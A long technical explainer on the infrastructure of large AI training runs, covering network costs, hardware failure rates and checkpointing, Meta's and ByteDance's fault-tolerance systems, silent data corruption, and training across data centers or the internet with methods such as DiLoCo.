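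Bonato and colleagues cite an estimate that the network accounts for roughly 20% of the cost of training frontier models. At that share, doubling the spending on the network raises the total cost by 20%, so training must become at least 20% faster to justify it. Halving the spending saves 10%, which is worthwhile if training takes no more than 11% longer. In the Llama example, doubling the bandwidth would save at most 0.13 seconds of the all-reduce, or 2% of the step, although exchanges that can't overlap with computation would also become faster.

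The network's share of power is smaller, at least for its optical parts. An 800-gigabit transceiver typically draws 15 watts, and the whole cluster uses 1,500 watts per GPU in the projection that Borrill reproduces. A two-layer network has two links per GPU with a transceiver at each end, so the four transceivers would draw 60 watts per GPU, or 4% of the total. With three layers, the share would be 6%. The switches and network cards use additional power.

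Co-packaged optics reduce this power. In most networks today, the transceiver is a separate module that plugs into the edge of the switch. The electrical signal weakens between the switch chip and the module, so the module needs a processor to restore it. Co-packaged optics convert the signal to light right beside the switch chip. Nvidia says this reduces the signal loss from about 22 decibels to 4 and makes the network about five times as power-efficient. If the optical parts used a fifth of the power in the estimate above, the cluster would save 3 to 5% of its electricity.

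Links with co-packaged optics may also fail less often. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) cites results from Meta in which these links lasted about five times as long between failures as links with plug-in modules. Dust, for example, can interrupt the light in a plug-in module. However, technicians cannot replace a failed co-packaged optical part separately, so designers have to build in spares.

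The same paper estimates that the improvement in reliability cuts the cost of training by about half, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's experience. Switches and cables caused only 5.3% of the interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, and the job made progress 95 to 97% of the time. Even a network that never failed would have saved less than 1% of the job's time by preventing interruptions.

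### Open standards

OpenAI, Microsoft and their suppliers have published the MRC specification under an open license. MRC borrows several methods from Ultra Ethernet Transport, another recent protocol for AI clusters, but stays closer to RoCE, so existing software needs less adaptation. It already runs on network cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom and on switches with Nvidia or Broadcom chips. A buyer can therefore combine parts from competing suppliers and still have multiple planes and fast recovery from broken links.

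Scale-up networks are more closely tied to one supplier. UALink is an alternative to NVLink, and Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program lets other companies connect their own processors to NVLink. A company that joins can choose a different chip but still depends on Nvidia for the links.

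## How to keep a large run going when parts fail

One failed chip stops an ordinary training run, because replicas wait for one another's gradients in every step and the rest of the chip's replica needs the part of the model it held. Communication software usually fixes the members of each group at the start, so the remaining chips can't continue without the failed one. Operators therefore stop every chip, replace the faulty server, load the last checkpoint on all the chips and repeat the work done since it was saved.

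Failures become more frequent as runs grow because every added chip can fail. If all chips fail independently at the same rate, doubling their number halves the average time between failures. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, found roughly this pattern on two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. Jobs on 8 GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours.

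### Effective training time and checkpoints

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that it keeps. Each failure costs the recovery time plus, on average, half the time between two checkpoints, since a failure can come at any moment between them. Saving checkpoints takes time too. For a run that doesn't have to queue for chips, Kokolis and colleagues combine these costs as

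effective training time ≈ (1 − (r + t/2)/m) / (1 + c/t),

where m is the average time between failures, r the recovery time, t the time between checkpoints and c the pause needed to save one. The approximation holds only if a failure costs much less time than m.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure but add more pauses. Together, the pauses and the lost work take up about c/t + t/(2m) of the time. This sum is smallest when its derivative, −c/t² + 1/(2m), is zero, which gives Young's formula:

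t = √(2cm).

Recovery time does not appear in Young's formula because a restart takes equally long whatever the interval.

Suppose the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP planned earlier uses 37,000 chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B had one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. At that rate, the run would fail every 50,000/37,000 = 1.35 hours on average, so m is 81 minutes. If saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and recovery takes 10 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 0.5 × 81) = 9 minutes. Each failure then loses an average of 14.5 minutes, 10 for recovery and 4.5 for redoing half an interval's work. The share of time spent on useful training is (1 − 14.5/81)/(1 + 0.5/9) = 78%, so a run planned for 100 days takes 128.

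| Case | Time between checkpoints | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 9 minutes | 78% |
| Checkpoints too frequent | 2 minutes | 69% |
| Checkpoints too rare | 30 minutes | 68% |
| Pause of 2.5 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 85% |
| Recovery in 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 86% |
| Both improvements | 2.6 minutes | 93% |

The interval doesn't need to be exact, since any value between 5 and 15 minutes loses at most two percentage points. Shortening the pause and the recovery helps much more.

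The pause for a checkpoint can be very short if the chips copy their data to the servers' ordinary memory and continue training while the servers store it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that works this way. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, it paused training for 0.02 seconds per checkpoint, compared with 13 seconds for a method that stops training until the checkpoint is complete. It could save a checkpoint after every step and lose less than 1% of training speed. Each server also sends a copy of its data to another server outside its parallel groups, so the data survives even if operators remove a whole group.

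### How often large runs fail

During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

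Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or one every 2.6 hours across the whole job. The rate per server was about 40% lower than the 3.8 for Llama 3.1 405B. Salpekar and colleagues list the most common causes as faults in high-bandwidth memory (22.9%), faults in devices on the PCIe connection (18.0%) and timeouts in the communication library (9.0%). Faulty GPU arithmetic had once been the leading cause, but Meta reduced its share to 7.4%, partly by isolating faulty GPUs quickly.

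The next table converts several failure rates to the same unit and scales them to 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server. RSC-1 and RSC-2 are the two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200s, which had 17 failures in 55 days. The ByteDance rate comes from a run of about three months on 9,600 GPUs and excludes planned code changes.

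| Run or cluster | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| RSC-1 | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Lablup | 4.9 | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| RSC-2 | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | 1.4 | 80 minutes |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because the companies count failures differently and Lablup's cluster is small. The rates also change over time, and RSC-1's ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year as a driver bug and a batch of bad network links came and went.

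A few servers often cause a large share of the trouble. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, sometimes because it had slowed down without failing. Kokolis and colleagues searched the failure histories of Meta's two clusters and identified 40 such "lemon" servers. The 24 in RSC-1 made up 1.2% of that cluster but affected 13% of its daily jobs. Removing lemon servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

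### Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta lost only 3 to 5% of its time on 32,000 GPUs by restarting everything after each failure. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery each time. That leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

Recovery takes longer on more GPUs, mainly because reconnecting them takes longer. Setting up the communication library took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software had to compile code and load data again. Finding a replacement server could add up to five minutes, but Meta avoided most of that delay by keeping spare servers ready.

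Meta's solution is to restart only the replica with the failed GPU while the others continue. The other replicas must be able to exchange gradients without it, and it must be able to rejoin without holding them up. Meta's test used 98,304 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. Each replica held a copy of a model with several trillion parameters.

#### The fault-tolerant all-reduce

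GPUs in the same position in different replicas hold the same part of the model, so each all-reduce between replicas is a ring of only 12 GPUs. Nvidia's library runs the exchange almost entirely on the GPUs, which are poorly suited to handling errors or changing the members of the ring. In Meta's version, the server's ordinary processor manages the connections and responds to errors, while the GPUs move and add the numbers. When a GPU fails, the run continues as follows:

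1. The other GPUs in the ring wait up to 60 seconds for its data, then report an error.
2. In each healthy replica, one GPU asks all the others whether they completed their exchanges. If they all did, the replica updates its parameters. Otherwise it discards its gradients and repeats the step.
3. The servers' processors agree on which replicas are healthy and form new rings without the failed one.
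4. Training continues with 11 replicas while the failed one gets a replacement server and restarts.

Checking within each replica prevents some of its GPUs from updating their parameters while others don't. One healthy replica can still apply an update that another skips, which leaves the second one step behind. It then catches up the same way a restarted replica does.

The new all-reduce was about as fast as Nvidia's. For 1 GB of data shared among 16 GPUs, it reached 45.5 GB/s, compared with 44.3 GB/s for Nvidia's library. In the large test, each GPU performed about 450 trillion FLOP/s, the same as without the fault-tolerant method.

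#### Catching up with a zero gradient

A restarted replica has to copy the current model from a healthy one, but the healthy replicas would normally complete another step in the meantime, so the copy would be out of date. Meta solved this by having the returning replica send a gradient of zero.

Suppose three replicas are about to start step 100 when a fourth returns. While these three process their data for step 100, the fourth copies the model from the end of step 99. All four then take part in the all-reduce. If the healthy replicas send gradients of 2, 4 and 3 for some parameter and the returning one sends 0, all four receive the sum, 9. Their models are therefore identical after step 100. From step 101, the fourth replica processes data as usual.

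The returning replica has to copy the model within one training step, which takes about 20 seconds. Its GPUs fetch their parts of the model directly from the memory of healthy servers, with the load spread across replicas. The copy travels over a separate network from the one used for training.

#### How much time it saved

With replica restarts, Salpekar and colleagues put the total stall per failure at three minutes. Repairing the failed replica still takes 10 minutes, but the other 11 work for 7 of them. The effective training time becomes

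(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

(The equation in the paper has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The three-minute figure depends on improvements that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. In the test, removing a replica stalled the others for about three minutes, and adding it back stalled them for another 100 seconds. Meta attributed 90 seconds of the first stall to a software bug and a feature that smooths changes in power use. It fixed the bug and found a way to prevent the delay caused by power smoothing, which should cut the total stall to about three minutes. With the measured stalls, the effective training time would be about 72%.

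#### Whether the model suffers

When a replica is missing, each step uses less data, which could make the model worse. The 98,000-GPU test was too short to show whether it does. Salpekar and colleagues instead trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs, using 500 billion tokens, and began removing replicas after 200 billion. In the most severe case, three replicas were missing at once for 4,000 steps.

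The loss and the scores on four test sets fluctuated more during failures, but ended close to those of a run without failures. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations. The results are reassuring for small models, but may not hold for a model with trillions of parameters.

### Why 18 minutes instead of 50

At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues attribute their 18-minute figure in one place to estimates from their studies and in another to production data, but they do not show how they calculated it.

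The figure may come from the older RSC-1 cluster, whose rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day gives one failure every 18.0 minutes on 98,304 GPUs. The match could be a coincidence, since neither paper links the two. Meta may also have expected a new cluster to be less reliable than an established one. Epoch AI notes that new hardware usually fails more often because of manufacturing and installation faults.

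The benefit of restarting only the failed replica depends heavily on how often failures occur. With a failure every 50 minutes and the same recovery times, effective training time is 80% when everything restarts and 93% when one replica does. The gain is 13 percentage points, compared with 36 if a failure comes every 18 minutes. Both calculations overstate the effective training time when everything restarts, because they leave out the work lost since the last checkpoint.

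### ByteDance's ByteRobust

Wan and colleagues report that ByteRobust identified 38,236 failures with clear error messages and 5,948 without them in three months. These totals cover ByteDance's whole training platform, which ran 778,135 jobs over a three-month period. The 9,600-GPU run had 175 incidents, including 20 restarts to change code or data. The share of its time spent on productive training reached 97%, then fell slightly as the team added code for longer texts and the hardware became less reliable.

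ByteRobust still restarts the whole job after a failure. It saves time by removing suspect servers quickly, even when the exact cause is unknown. Continuous checks look for problems such as overheating GPUs, lost network connections and operating-system errors. If they clearly identify a faulty server, ByteRobust replaces it immediately. Otherwise it runs tests, tries a simple restart and then undoes recent code changes. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, replacing servers flagged by the continuous checks resolved 33% of failures, simple restarts 23% and undoing code changes 9%.

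A job can also hang without any error message. ByteRobust then compares which line of code each process has reached. Most processes are usually waiting at the same point, so the few that stopped elsewhere indicate where the fault is. ByteRobust removes the whole parallel group they belong to, such as a pipeline of eight servers, although usually only one or two are faulty. Losing several healthy servers for a while wastes less computing time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a long investigation.

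ByteDance keeps spare servers with the software already loaded. It has enough to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time, which takes only four spares for a job on 1,024 servers. Updating a job's code without giving up its servers took 65 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, compared with 768 seconds to stop the job and schedule it again.

### Silent data corruption

A defective chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces this silent data corruption to manufacturing defects that escaped testing, to aging, and to circuits that are slightly too slow at certain voltages or clock speeds. Some defects cause errors only occasionally, so the errors are hard to reproduce.

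The effect of an error depends on which bit is wrong. A floating-point number has exponent bits, which set its size, and mantissa bits, which set its digits. A mantissa error may change the number only slightly, while an exponent error can turn 3.141 into 3,248. The effect also depends on where in training the error occurs. An error in an activation affects one step's calculations, but an error in a weight's gradient goes straight into the model, and the all-reduce spreads it to every replica.

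Corruption can appear as a sudden jump in the loss or as "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer gives for an undefined result, but it can also go unnoticed. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly grew by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to one expert in one layer, so engineers could identify the server that had held them.

Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in an H100's circuits and reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated rare errors, but moderately frequent errors could ruin training if they affected certain circuits or number formats. The runs averaged about 1.5 hours of computing time each, so they don't show how a small persistent error would affect a model trained for months.

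#### How often it happens

Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B to silent corruption. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption, or about one every two days at the job's overall failure rate.

Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. Investigations took several hours to several days, so a faulty server could keep causing interruptions before anyone found it. These counts include only detected corruption, so the true frequency is higher than any of them.

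#### How to find the faulty machine

The basic method is to give every server the same calculation and compare the results. The software must always perform the operations in the same order, because otherwise rounding can make healthy chips give slightly different results. Meta built a version of its training software that does this. It runs on one server at a time, and engineers compare the resulting checkpoints. ByteDance's servers each run one training step of a small reference model with fixed weights and inputs, and any server whose output differs by even one bit is suspect.

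Testing each server separately can miss faults that appear only when servers work together. In those cases, ByteRobust repeats part of the training job on small groups of servers. Suppose one of 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive servers and finds an error in the group 12, 13, 14 and 15. It then regroups them by the remainder when each server's number is divided by six, and finds an error in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Server 13 is the faulty one because it is the only server in both groups.

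This method assumes that one server is at fault and that the error appears both times. ByteDance needed it for 1.23% of failures in its largest jobs. Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only about 70% of the faulty GPUs there. Even with ByteRobust, incidents that produced NaN values took 71 minutes to resolve on average, compared with 93 seconds for ordinary GPU software errors.

### Will failures limit the size of training runs?

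Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. It starts from one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and estimates that saving a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes 2.5 seconds. For 16,384 GPUs, Young's formula then gives a checkpoint about every four minutes, and the run loses 2.1% of its time to saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. Failures would come as fast as checkpoints could be saved only at about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead copied its 4 GB of checkpoint data to four others at 50 GB/s, saving would take 0.32 seconds and the limit would rise to about 560 million GPUs.

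Spare hardware would not be a serious obstacle either. A cluster of one million GPUs has 125,000 servers, and about 20 would fail every hour. If replacing each one took a day, 480 spare servers, or 0.4% of the cluster, would be enough.

The argument that storing checkpoints need not limit a run is convincing. But Epoch AI leaves recovery time out of the formula behind these limits, even though it lists recovery among the losses from a failure. If every failure stops all the chips for 10 minutes, as Meta found at 98,000 GPUs, a run has no time left to train once failures come every 10 minutes. At Epoch AI's failure rate, that happens at 300,000 GPUs. With replica restarts and a three-minute stall, it happens at one million. At the lower failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, these two limits rise to about 500,000 and 1.7 million GPUs.

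These limits apply to particular recovery methods, which developers can improve. Meta's 60-second wait to detect a failure, for example, accounts for a third of the three-minute stall. Runs could also grow further if healthy groups of chips kept training when another group failed. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the chips into groups that train separately and regularly combine their parameters through a coordinator, which does not wait for a missing group.

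They simulated this design with one failure per chip per year, nearly six times the rate during Llama 3.1 405B's training. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. In the third column, the chips form a single group that can continue with fewer chips after a short pause.

| Simulated chips | Chips with as many failures at Llama's rate | One group, full restart | One group, continues with fewer chips | Eight separate groups |
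|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.9 million | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 7 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 14 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The simulation assumes the system reorganizes itself in tens of seconds, much faster than Meta's 10-minute restart, so the results for a single group look better than Meta's experience would suggest. The eight-group design depends less on this assumption because a failure interrupts only one group.

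Splitting the chips into separate groups did not noticeably harm the models in Google's tests. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained this way on a trillion tokens with the failures expected on 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8% on text tests. With ordinary training, the average was 69.7% with the same failures and 70.1% without any. The largest model the team trained in separate groups had 9 billion parameters, and the physical system used only thousands of chips.

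## How to train across separate data centers

A developer trains one model in several data centers if no single site can power enough chips, or if the developer's chips are already in different places. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for linking sites in different states. In the US, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* New generations of chips also reach some sites before others (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Once training runs reach their useful limit of about nine months, developers will also need more chips to make runs larger, and Epoch AI says one way to get them is to spread a run over more clusters.

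The connection between the sites determines which methods work. Neighboring buildings can share one network, as four Meta buildings did in a test on 98,000 GPUs. Sites in different regions need private fiber, which can carry as much data as the developer pays for but adds milliseconds of delay. Strangers' machines connected over the internet have far less bandwidth. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, less than a ten-thousandth of what one Blackwell GPU can send over its cluster's network.

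### What companies have documented

Google trained its first Gemini model at several sites, with several clusters at each. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, Google placed one replica of the model in each "superpod" of 4,096 TPU v4 chips and combined the replicas' gradients in every step. Only this data-parallel exchange had to leave a superpod. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the run among nearby buildings. Epoch AI guesses there were two to four, based on its estimate of the model's training compute.

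OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on multiple clusters, but those clusters could have been side by side. An OpenAI paper on power use describes jobs that fill most of a data center, or several data centers on the same grid.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft has laid or bought 120,000 miles of fiber for the network that connects its AI sites, and says the network can carry up to 400 terabits per second. It describes the sites as working together on one job, but does not name a model that it trained across both. The link could be useful even without such a run, because Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data as work it can assign to different sites.

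Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, had earlier suggested that linked sites would need to be fairly close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. When the Atlanta site opened, he said that developers needed to be able to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

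In 2026, OpenAI reported training frontier models in Abilene, Texas, and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, but did not say that any single run used both. The pre-training of GPT-6 Astra, the year's largest well-documented run, took place in Abilene, so it does not show that training over long distances works.

The clearest test of ordinary training over a long distance comes from Nvidia, which trained Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs at one site, then on about 1,500 at each of two sites 1,000 km apart. The two-site run reached over 96% of the single-site speed. This supports the method, but not its use at the largest scale, since GPT-6 Astra used more than 30 times as many GPUs.

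### A trillion parameters over 1,000 km

Suppose two sites 1,000 km apart train a model with a trillion parameters. The chips at each site first add up their own gradients, so only one set has to travel in each direction. At two bytes per parameter, that is 2 TB, or 16 terabits. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the transfer can use all of that time, the link needs

16 terabits / 20 seconds = 0.8 terabits per second

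in each direction, or 800 gigabits per second. One optical channel can carry that much.

In practice, less time is available, because the gradients appear only during the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of the step, or 13 seconds. This raises the required bandwidth to 1.2 terabits per second. If the exchange can't overlap with computation and the developer accepts a 5% delay, the transfer has to finish in one second, which requires 16 terabits per second. Epoch AI assumes that each pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second. The transfer would need 20 of these channels, so a single pair would still be enough.

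Light in a fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer. Over 1,000 km, this adds 5 milliseconds each way, or 10 for a round trip, which is 0.05% of the training step. The distance also requires more data in transit. To sustain 100 GB/s (800 gigabits per second) with a 10-millisecond round trip, the sender must send 1 GB before the first confirmation returns.

The 5-millisecond delay over 1,000 km would make tensor parallelism between sites impractical. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with eight tensor-parallel exchanges per microbatch. If every exchange crossed that distance, the delay alone would add 5 seconds per microbatch, almost as long as the model's whole training step. Developers therefore keep each replica of the model at one site and send only data-parallel traffic between sites.

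Epoch AI has made a similar calculation for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The hypothetical run uses 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern US, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, connected by a 4,800-km ring of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes 4.8 seconds. With 6,000 terabits per second between neighboring sites, sending the gradients takes 0.19 seconds, and the distance adds 0.024 seconds. Even if communication and computation did not overlap, the run would take less than 5% longer.

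Epoch AI estimates that the network connecting the sites would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the racks of chips. The cost of fiber is therefore a weak reason to avoid splitting training across several sites.

The step length is a less certain assumption. Epoch AI gets 4.8 seconds from a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which it extrapolates from the square-root rule for the critical batch size. If useful batches stop growing at 17 million tokens, as the OLMo measurements suggest, the run would need a step every 0.07 seconds to finish in 100 days, and the exchange would take three times as long. A single site would also struggle to complete steps so quickly, but it would avoid the delay from light travelling 4,800 km.

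### DiLoCo

If the link is too slow for an exchange in every step, the sites can train separately for a while and then combine their models. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* both set out the procedure:

1. All sites start from the same parameters.
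2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps with an inner optimizer, usually AdamW, a version of Adam.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients over the network.
5. An outer optimizer applies the average to the starting parameters, and every site continues from the result.

The outer optimizer is usually gradient descent with Nesterov momentum. It keeps a running total v of past outer gradients, so that the parameters move further in a direction that has persisted over several rounds:

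v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here θ is a parameter, Δ the average outer gradient, η the outer learning rate and μ the share of the running total that the optimizer keeps.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 at one site and 0.80 at the other. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, and their average is 0.15. Averaging the two models would give 0.85. With μ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and a previous v of 0.20, the new v is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.31, and the parameter becomes 1 − 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.8 × 0.31) ≈ 0.80. Google found that this outer step gives much better models than averaging alone.

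DiLoCo is not equivalent to ordinary training. After the first inner step, the sites have different parameters, so each computes its gradients for a slightly different model. In exchange, total traffic falls by a factor of H. The original experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of performance, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025)

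The basic method still sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. With 100 inner steps of 20 seconds each, the two sites in the example would train for 2,000 seconds and then exchange 16 terabits. The exchange would take another 100 seconds on a link of 160 gigabits per second.

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, avoids this burst by dividing the parameters into fragments and sending each at a different step. The chips keep training during the transfer and apply the combined fragment a few steps later. The table shows the bandwidth needed in the example if the traffic is spread evenly.

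| Time between exchanges of each parameter | Bits per parameter | Gigabits per second in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (ordinary training) | 16 | 800 |
| 24 steps | 16 | 33 |
| 100 steps | 16 | 8 |
| 100 steps | 4 | 2 |

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every site to keep pace with the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version that Google tested with simulated chip failures, removes this requirement. Its coordinator, which runs on ordinary processors, can proceed with a fragment from just one group of chips, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens since the last exchange, and to groups that took fewer steps to process them.

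The brief wait matters a lot. Google trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight groups of TPUs from two generations. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google then added further differences in speed.

| Coordinator's rule | Time spent on useful training | Average on text tests | Average on vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
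| Proceed with any one group | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Proceed with one, but wait briefly for more | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

The method can also use chips that are available only part of the time. In another test, Google raised the number of groups from 4 to 16 for half of the run's computation. This shortened training by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary data parallelism.

### Gradient compression

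Developers can also send less data in each exchange. Quantization stores every number in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, used 8 bits per number in its exchanges, and Streaming DiLoCo used 4. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, either the largest or a random selection.

Both methods discard information, so developers often add error feedback, which saves the part that was not sent and adds it to the next exchange. Suppose a gradient is 0.4 in every exchange, but the format allows only whole numbers. Without error feedback, the site would always send 0. With it, the site first sends 0 and saves the 0.4. Adding that to the next gradient gives 0.8, which rounds to 1 and leaves an error of −0.2. Over five exchanges, the site sends 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to the correct total of 2.

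The savings from using fewer bits per number and sending fewer numbers multiply, but not always fully. Epoch AI calculates that going from 8 bits to 4 and sending a quarter of the numbers would allow a model eight times as large on the same connection. This ignores the data needed to identify which numbers a site has sent. A yes-or-no list takes one bit per parameter, as much as the values themselves (4 bits for a quarter of the parameters), and reduces the gain to fourfold. Sites don't need to send this list if they select the numbers at random and all generate the selection from the same starting number.

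### Quality in the largest tests

In Google's simulations of training across eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo required 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while ordinary data parallelism required 198, about 235 times as much. Decoupled DiLoCo exchanged each parameter once every 24 steps, which alone would reduce the bandwidth 24-fold. Most of the remaining reduction probably comes from sending data during computation instead of in short bursts.

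| Test | Model | Where it ran | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 340 billion parameters | Two sites, 1,000 km apart | Ordinary data parallelism | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion, 1 trillion tokens | Eight groups | Exchange every 24 steps | 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active, 170 billion tokens | Eight groups | Exchange every 24 steps | 67.9% on text tests, against 68.4% |
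| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions | Links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times as fast as ordinary synchronization |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | The internet | Exchange every 100 steps, in 8 bits | Similar to another model with about the same compute |

The four-region run is the most realistic test of DiLoCo on private links, but Douillard gives no test scores for the model it trained. The fair comparisons of quality come from the smaller models, where scores differ by no more than about half a percentage point.

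Those small differences could still correspond to a substantial loss of effective compute. Epoch AI cites an earlier study of DiLoCo in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By the rule that loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, such a cut raises the loss by only about 2%, which benchmark scores might not reveal. Google has since started averaging the lengths and directions of the groups' outer gradients separately, and reports that this helps when there are many groups. Measuring the remaining penalty would require comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss.

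### Training over the internet

Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Volunteers' machines also differ in speed and can drop out at any time. Prime Intellect puts the bandwidth between scattered machines at 200 megabits to 100 gigabits per second.

Prime Intellect first reproduced DiLoCo in a run that spanned three countries on two continents and kept the chips busy 90 to 95% of the time. In its later INTELLECT-1 run, the machines trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7 minutes, so they spent about 16% of the time waiting. The run reduced traffic about 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step.

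Pluralis uses pipeline parallelism instead, so no machine has to store the whole model. It makes the activations that machines exchange up to 100 times smaller by restricting them to a small set of directions. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way.

The largest completed pre-training runs that Epoch AI listed in December 2025 used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 1,600 times the upper figure. Covenant AI was then training a larger, 72-billion-parameter model on a network about 300 times slower than a leading data center.

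The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers would have to contribute an enormous number of chips. At the peak speed of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, a 100-day run would reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An AI network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

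Model quality would also be lower with so many participants. If every eightfold increase in the number of groups multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of a central run. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the eight groups in the study, so the true figure could be much larger or smaller.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the chips only generate attempts and don't exchange gradients with one another, so a slow machine doesn't delay the others.

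Generation takes more chip time than the backward pass because producing one token at a time leaves the chip mostly waiting for memory. The generating chips can also use slightly old parameters, often 2 to 5 updates behind, so they can keep generating while new parameters arrive.

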